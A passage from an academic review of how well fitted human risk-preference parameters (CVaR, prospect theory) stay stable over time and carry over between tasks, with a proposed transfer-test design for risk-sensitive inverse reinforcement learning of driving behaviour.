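Singh and colleagues argue for coherent risk measures in settings such as driving, where losses can be catastrophic and nobody knows the odds. The possibility of catastrophe is a weaker reason to prefer these measures than it seems, because prospect theory also gives rare disasters extra weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large loss is as bad as a certain loss of 4.4 times the expected loss. With CVaR at α = 0.05, the multiple is 20. The models differ here in degree, and a different weighting parameter could narrow the gap.

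The point about unknown odds is stronger. A weighting function needs a probability to transform, and a driver behind an erratic car may not have one in mind. An envelope needs only limits on what the driver considers possible. Hey and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each colour its own weight, but a large task would then need a separate parameter for every event.

Coherent measures also make planning easier to compute, because the analyst can use linear programs and work backwards through a sequence of decisions. Singh and colleagues contrast this with Ratliff and Mazumdar's method, which must solve the whole decision problem again for every set of parameters, though they concede that most IRL methods based on the Boltzmann rule must do the same. Singh and colleagues' method needs less computation partly because it assumes that the driver plans only a short way ahead, and an analyst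 could make the same assumption when using prospect theory.

The strongest evidence for prospect theory comes from people who face both gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's median student required a possible win of $202 to accept an equal chance of losing $100. CVaR can reproduce this with an α of about 0.75, which raises the weight on the loss from one half to two thirds. But with the same α, an even chance of losing $100 or nothing is as bad as a certain loss of $67, whereas the students' median answer was $42. A mixture of CVaRs cannot fit the two answers any better, because its predictions for both gambles depend on the same weight, the one it gives to the worse half of the outcomes. Prospect theory can fit both because loss aversion affects the first gamble and cancels out of the second.

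This advantage matters most in investing, gambling and other tasks where people can finish ahead or behind. When a driver follows an erratic car, almost every outcome is a loss, and the analyst rarely knows what the driver would count as a gain.

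## Do fitted risk parameters carry over from one task to another?

Most evidence suggests that an α or a loss-aversion factor fitted in one task poorly predicts what a person does in another. Prospect-theory parameters are moderately stable when people repeat the same task, but they agree only weakly between tasks, and choices in gambling tasks predict little about risk-taking in daily life. Noisy measurement explains some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it.

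Retest stability, agreement between tasks, and prediction of everyday behavior are separate tests of a fitted risk parameter, and a parameter can pass one and fail the others. Someone whose α is 0.5 in a driving simulator may have a different α there a week later, or a different α in a card game the same afternoon. Their α may also be the same in both tasks and still not predict how fast they drive home.

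### The same task a week later

In 2012, Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur published an experiment on the stability of prospect-theory parameters, and several researchers have since reanalysed it. In two sessions a week apart, 64 people each faced 138 choices between gambles, with outcomes from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. Only 38 of the problems appeared in both sessions. After each session, participants received a scaled-down payment for one of their choices.

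Median parameter estimates changed little between two sessions in a reanalysis by Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*. The median exponent of the value function was 0.52 in the first session and 0.57 in the second, and median loss aversion was 1.12 and then 1.20. But medians would also stay the same if people swapped parameters with one another. In *Temporal Stability of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Lau, Yoo and Zhao (2023) therefore distinguish stability of the population's distribution from stability of each individual, which they measure by the correlation between a person's preferences at different times. An analyst needs individual stability to predict a particular driver's choices.

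Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, describe the correlations between individuals' parameters in the two sessions as moderate. Their results show that the size of the correlation depends partly on how the analyst fits the model. A hierarchical fit estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, on the assumption that they are often errors. TAX is a rival to prospect theory in which people shift attention from better outcomes to worse ones. Its consistency parameter had a retest correlation of 0.74 when Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted each person separately, but only 0.29 with the hierarchical fit. People with extreme values in the first session tended to have them again in the second, so the pull towards the average removed real differences between people.

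The hierarchical estimates did differ less between sessions in absolute terms, and both methods predicted people's later choices about equally well. Scheibehenne and Pachur suggest that hierarchical fitting may help mainly when there is little data on each person or when people are very similar. IRL has little data on each person, since the recording of a driver may last only a minute.

*Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) found a similar pattern when 86 people were tested twice, a month apart. The aggregate estimates were remarkably stable, but those for a third of the individuals changed significantly.

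The largest body of evidence comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk preference and estimated the measures' reliability, which is the proportion of variation between people that is not random error.

| Type of measure | Example | Average reliability | Lowest and highest domain |
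|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | "Do you generally take risks?" | 0.61 | occupational 0.52, recreational 0.66 |
| Reported frequency | drinks in the past week | 0.60 | ethical 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Behavioural task | balloon game, choices between lotteries | 0.25 | insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

Behavioural tasks usually consist of many choices, while most of the questionnaires in this collection use a single question. The single questions are still far more reliable. Part of this advantage may be spurious, because people can remember how they described themselves last time, and how much a smoker smokes is stable for reasons that have little to do with risk.

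As the time between measurements grew, the correlations fell clearly for questionnaires but less for behavioural tasks. If people's attitudes in the tasks were drifting, longer gaps should have lowered the correlations more. Most of the tasks' unreliability therefore seems to come from noise in each measurement.

None of this is direct evidence about driving. The behavioural tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues found cover only four financial domains, such as investment and gambling, and the evidence on other kinds of risk comes from questionnaires.

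### How noise limits the agreement between tasks

Noise in two tasks lowers the correlation between them even if each person has the same attitude in both. Suppose each score is the sum of a true attitude and an independent error, and across people the attitude has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3. Each score then has a variance of 4, so its reliability is 1/4. The two scores share only the attitude, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/4.

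More generally,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tasks. With the figures for investment and insurance tasks, 0.33 and 0.21, the ceiling is 0.26. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.13 has therefore found half of what is possible, and should estimate the correlation between the underlying attitudes at 0.5.

The formula can also mislead in the other direction. Dividing by a small ceiling magnifies every error in the observed correlation, and the errors in the two tasks may not be independent. If someone is tired on the day they do both, the shared error will raise the correlation.

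Repeating the measurement raises the ceiling. The average of k independent repeats has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

so nine repeats of a task with a reliability of 0.25 would reach 0.75. Adding trials to one session may achieve less, because the person's mood and strategy that day affect all of them. In the meta-analysis, the number of items in a measure explained less than 0.1 per cent of the differences in retest correlations.

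### Six tasks in one morning

Researchers in the Basel–Berlin Risk Study gave 1,507 people aged 20 to 36 six behavioural tasks with real money at stake. Four involved choices between lotteries, either written out or shown as black and white marbles. The other two were the balloon game and a card game in which players turn over cards to win points until they stop or hit a losing card. Everyone completed all six within two and a half hours, so attitudes had little time to change.

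Compared with a player who maximises expected winnings, everyone was risk-averse in the balloon game, while 79 per cent were risk-seeking in the card game. The games have the same basic structure, with players deciding after each success whether to go on. Yet an α fitted to the balloon game would wrongly predict that most players are risk-averse in the card game.

People's rankings relative to one another were only weakly correlated between tasks, with rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.34. The correlation between the balloon and card games was 0.14. If both games had the average reliability of 0.25, this would imply a true correlation of 0.56, but with a reliability of 0.5 it would imply only 0.28. The researchers report that correcting for measurement error left the overall pattern largely unchanged. They also corrected the balloon results for learning, since players had to discover the odds,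 and this made little difference.

Inconsistent choices could still come from consistent parameters, because prospect theory predicts caution in some gambles and risk-taking in others. The researchers tested this by fitting cumulative prospect theory to each person's choices in the card game and two of the lottery tasks. The rank correlations between the fitted parameters were even lower, between 0.01 and 0.12. The medians also differed widely. Median loss aversion was 1.36 and 1.64 in the lottery tasks but 0.43 in the card game, where losses apparently counted for less than half as much as gains. The median exponent was 0.62 and 0.86 in the lottery tasks but 0.10 in the card game. Doubling a prize therefore adds 54 or 82 per cent to its value with the lottery exponents, but only 7 per cent with the card game exponent.

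An exponent of 0.10 seems to reflect inattention more than a preference. In the card game, the best model for 36 per cent of players was one in which the player ignores the prizes, the losses and the number of losing cards, and turns over cards at a fixed rate. Fitting a value function to such a player will produce a nearly flat curve, which is little evidence of how they value money. Only 17 per cent of people had the same best-fitting model in all three tasks, and that model was always prospect theory. Even these people were no more consistent than the rest. The researchers conclude that people use different strategies in different tasks and construct their preferences as they go.

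Learning parameters have a similar problem. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session. Noise and exploration parameters carried over to some extent, though less than they could have, while learning rates did not carry over. Using different learning rates in different tasks may be sensible, because a person should learn quickly when the odds keep changing and slowly when they are fixed. These differences are a particular concern for Shen and colleagues' method, because its value function also affects the speed of learning.

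### From the laboratory to ordinary life

In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues used the Basel–Berlin data to compare behavioural tasks with questionnaires, including ones that ask how often people do risky things. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, they analysed 39 scales and found that correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same type and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different types.

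Measurement noise explains only part of the low agreement. With reliabilities of 0.25 for a task and 0.60 for a report of real behaviour, the highest correlation we could expect to observe is 0.39, so an observed correlation of 0.13 implies a true correlation of about one-third. Bagaïni and colleagues also found low agreement in their much larger collection, and question whether the measures capture the same thing.

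Frey and colleagues found a common factor behind the 39 measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variance explained by their statistical model, and had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months in a group of 109 people. Combining many measures appears to give a much more stable result than any one task. The model also contained seven specific factors, including one for traffic and another for choices between lotteries. These were uncorrelated with one another, so in this model an analyst can learn about someone's driving from their lottery choices only through the general factor. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports that Frey and colleagues also found a substantial gap between behavioural tasks and stated willingness to take risks.

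Self-reports are an imperfect test because people may misremember or misstate what they do, a problem that insurance records avoid. In 2011, Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum compared the deductibles that households chose for their car and home insurance. A lower deductible means a higher premium but less to pay after a claim. They rejected the hypothesis that each household had one stable level of risk aversion, because many were more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

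Their test assumed that households maximise expected utility and know how likely they are to make a claim. If people weight probabilities, a household with stable preferences can fail the test. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, a 10 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight 1.7 times its probability, and a 5 per cent chance gets 2.2 times. An analyst who assumed expected utility would therefore find different levels of risk aversion for two policies with different claim rates, even if the household's prospect-theory parameters were the same for both.

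### Why estimates disagree

A poor choice of model can make stable risk preferences look unstable in simpler cases too. Suppose someone considers a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 as bad as a sure loss of 15.9, and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as bad as a sure loss of 159. CVaR fits both answers with an α of 0.63, but entropic risk requires a λ of 0.01 for the small stake and 0.001 for the large one. An analyst using only entropic risk would report that the person's risk aversion fell by 90 per cent between the two tasks.

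Fitted parameters can also change while the preferences they describe stay the same, because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. In the 2014 reanalysis, the estimates of the group's average exponent and consistency parameter had a correlation of −0.92. The exponent can also trade off against probability weighting. An exponent of 0.88 with a decision weight of 0.17 makes a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 equivalent to a sure loss of 13.4, and so does an exponent of 0.60 with a weight of 0.30. The 2012 study of 86 people also warns about comparing parameters directly.

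People's attitudes to risk may also really depend on the task. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) examined two large data sets in which people had completed many measures. In questionnaires, people with better memory and numeracy reported slightly more tolerance for risk. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, but the results varied widely between tasks, and the way each task presented its choices could explain this variation. This pattern is hard to attribute to random error, because random error would weaken every correlation regardless of how the experimenter arranged the options.

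An experimenter can separate these explanations by having the same people do both tasks twice, on different days. Suppose the retest correlations are 0.6 and 0.5. If noise were the only problem, the correlation between tasks should be close to √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.55. If it is 0.2, noise alone can't explain the low correlation, and the underlying correlation is about 0.37.

The experimenter should then repeat the calculation with predictions instead of parameters, for example by using each fit to compute sure equivalents for the same set of gambles. If the parameters disagree but the sure equivalents agree, differences in one parameter were offsetting differences in another. If the sure equivalents are stable within each task but disagree between tasks, either the person's attitude to risk has changed or the model is wrong for one of the tasks. Fitting other models helps to tell which, because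 finding one whose parameters do carry over would show that the apparent change came from the original model.

### What risk-sensitive IRL has tested

The car-following study used one minute of driving to predict the next, so it tested drivers again almost immediately and on the same task. If a driver settled into a habit in the first minute, that minute would predict the second well, whatever the reason for the habit.

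Two studies come closer to a transfer test. Kwon and colleagues predicted each player's moves in a second maze with the same rules and odds, so their result supports transfer between layouts, but not between different kinds of task. It also doesn't show that the parameters capture differences between players. Prospect theory might have predicted the moves equally well with the average player's parameters, which would mean that people in general overweight small chances in this game.

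Lazzati and Metelli took each person's utility curve from single gambles and tested it on a five-step problem. But their comparison favoured the square-root curve partly because it compresses differences in money.

To avoid this problem, the analyst could take one curve at a time and rank all 15 participants by how close their plans come to the best plan under that curve. The compression would then affect everyone in a ranking alike. The participant whose curve it is should usually rank near the top if risk attitudes carry over from the gambles, and about eighth on average if they don't.

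The published driving data would allow a similar check. An analyst could predict each driver's second minute with that driver's own parameters and with those of the other nine, then count how often the driver's own parameters predict best. But ten people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.5 between two sets of parameters would be compatible with a true value from −0.19 to 0.86.

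Cheng and colleagues propose that an automated financial adviser could learn a client's risk aversion from a series of questions and then recommend a long-term portfolio. This application depends on risk aversion carrying over from the questions to the portfolio. Their simulations assume that each client has the same risk measure in every environment, so they can show whether the questions identify that measure, but not whether a real client would want it applied to their savings.

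### Designing a transfer test

A useful test could use three tasks. The first would be car-following, with a published score that the experimenters convert into money. The second would present the same sequence of choices, odds and payoffs as an abstract game without cars. The third would be a game with different odds and a different sequence of choices. If parameters don't carry over from the first task to the second, being in a car matters in itself. If they carry over to the second but not the third, the change in the odds or the sequence of choices must be responsible.

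In every task, the experimenters should tell people the odds and how the score works. Otherwise, a change in beliefs or in unstated penalties could look like a change in risk attitude. Each person should do each task on two separate days, with the order varied between people.

The analyst would fit several risk models to the driving task, freeze the risk parameters and predict choices in the other tasks. The consistency parameter β should be estimated afresh from a few practice rounds, since it may differ between tasks. To judge the result, let L be the average log-likelihood per choice on the second day of the new task. Then

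transfer = (L_own − L_group) / (L_retest − L_group)

where L_own uses the person's parameters from the driving task, L_group uses parameters fitted to everyone else in the new task, and L_retest uses the person's own parameters from the first day of the new task. If the three values are −0.58, −0.60 and −0.50, the parameters from driving provide 20 per cent of the improvement that knowing the person could provide. If L_retest is no higher than L_group, the new task does not measure individual differences well enough for the test to mean anything.

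The designer of a self-driving car that meets strangers may not need parameters fitted to each driver. But the average driver's parameters from one task would still have to predict the average driver's choices in another, and the contrast between the balloon and card games suggests that averages can also fail to carry over.

The analyst also has to fit the model under different assumptions about planning, because the fitted α depends on them. If one task has a single stage and another has several, a wrong assumption alone could make the fitted parameters differ. The test should therefore include both single choices and sequences of choices with the same odds and payoffs.

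The number of people needed to detect a correlation between tasks depends heavily on the tasks' reliability. Suppose the true correlation between attitudes in two tasks is 0.5. If both tasks have a reliability of 0.25, the expected correlation is 0.125, and an experimenter would need about 500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If both have a reliability of 0.75, the expected correlation is 0.375 and about 54 people are enough. For an experiment in a driving simulator, it may be cheaper to improve reliability by inviting 54 people back several times than to recruit 500 for one visit.
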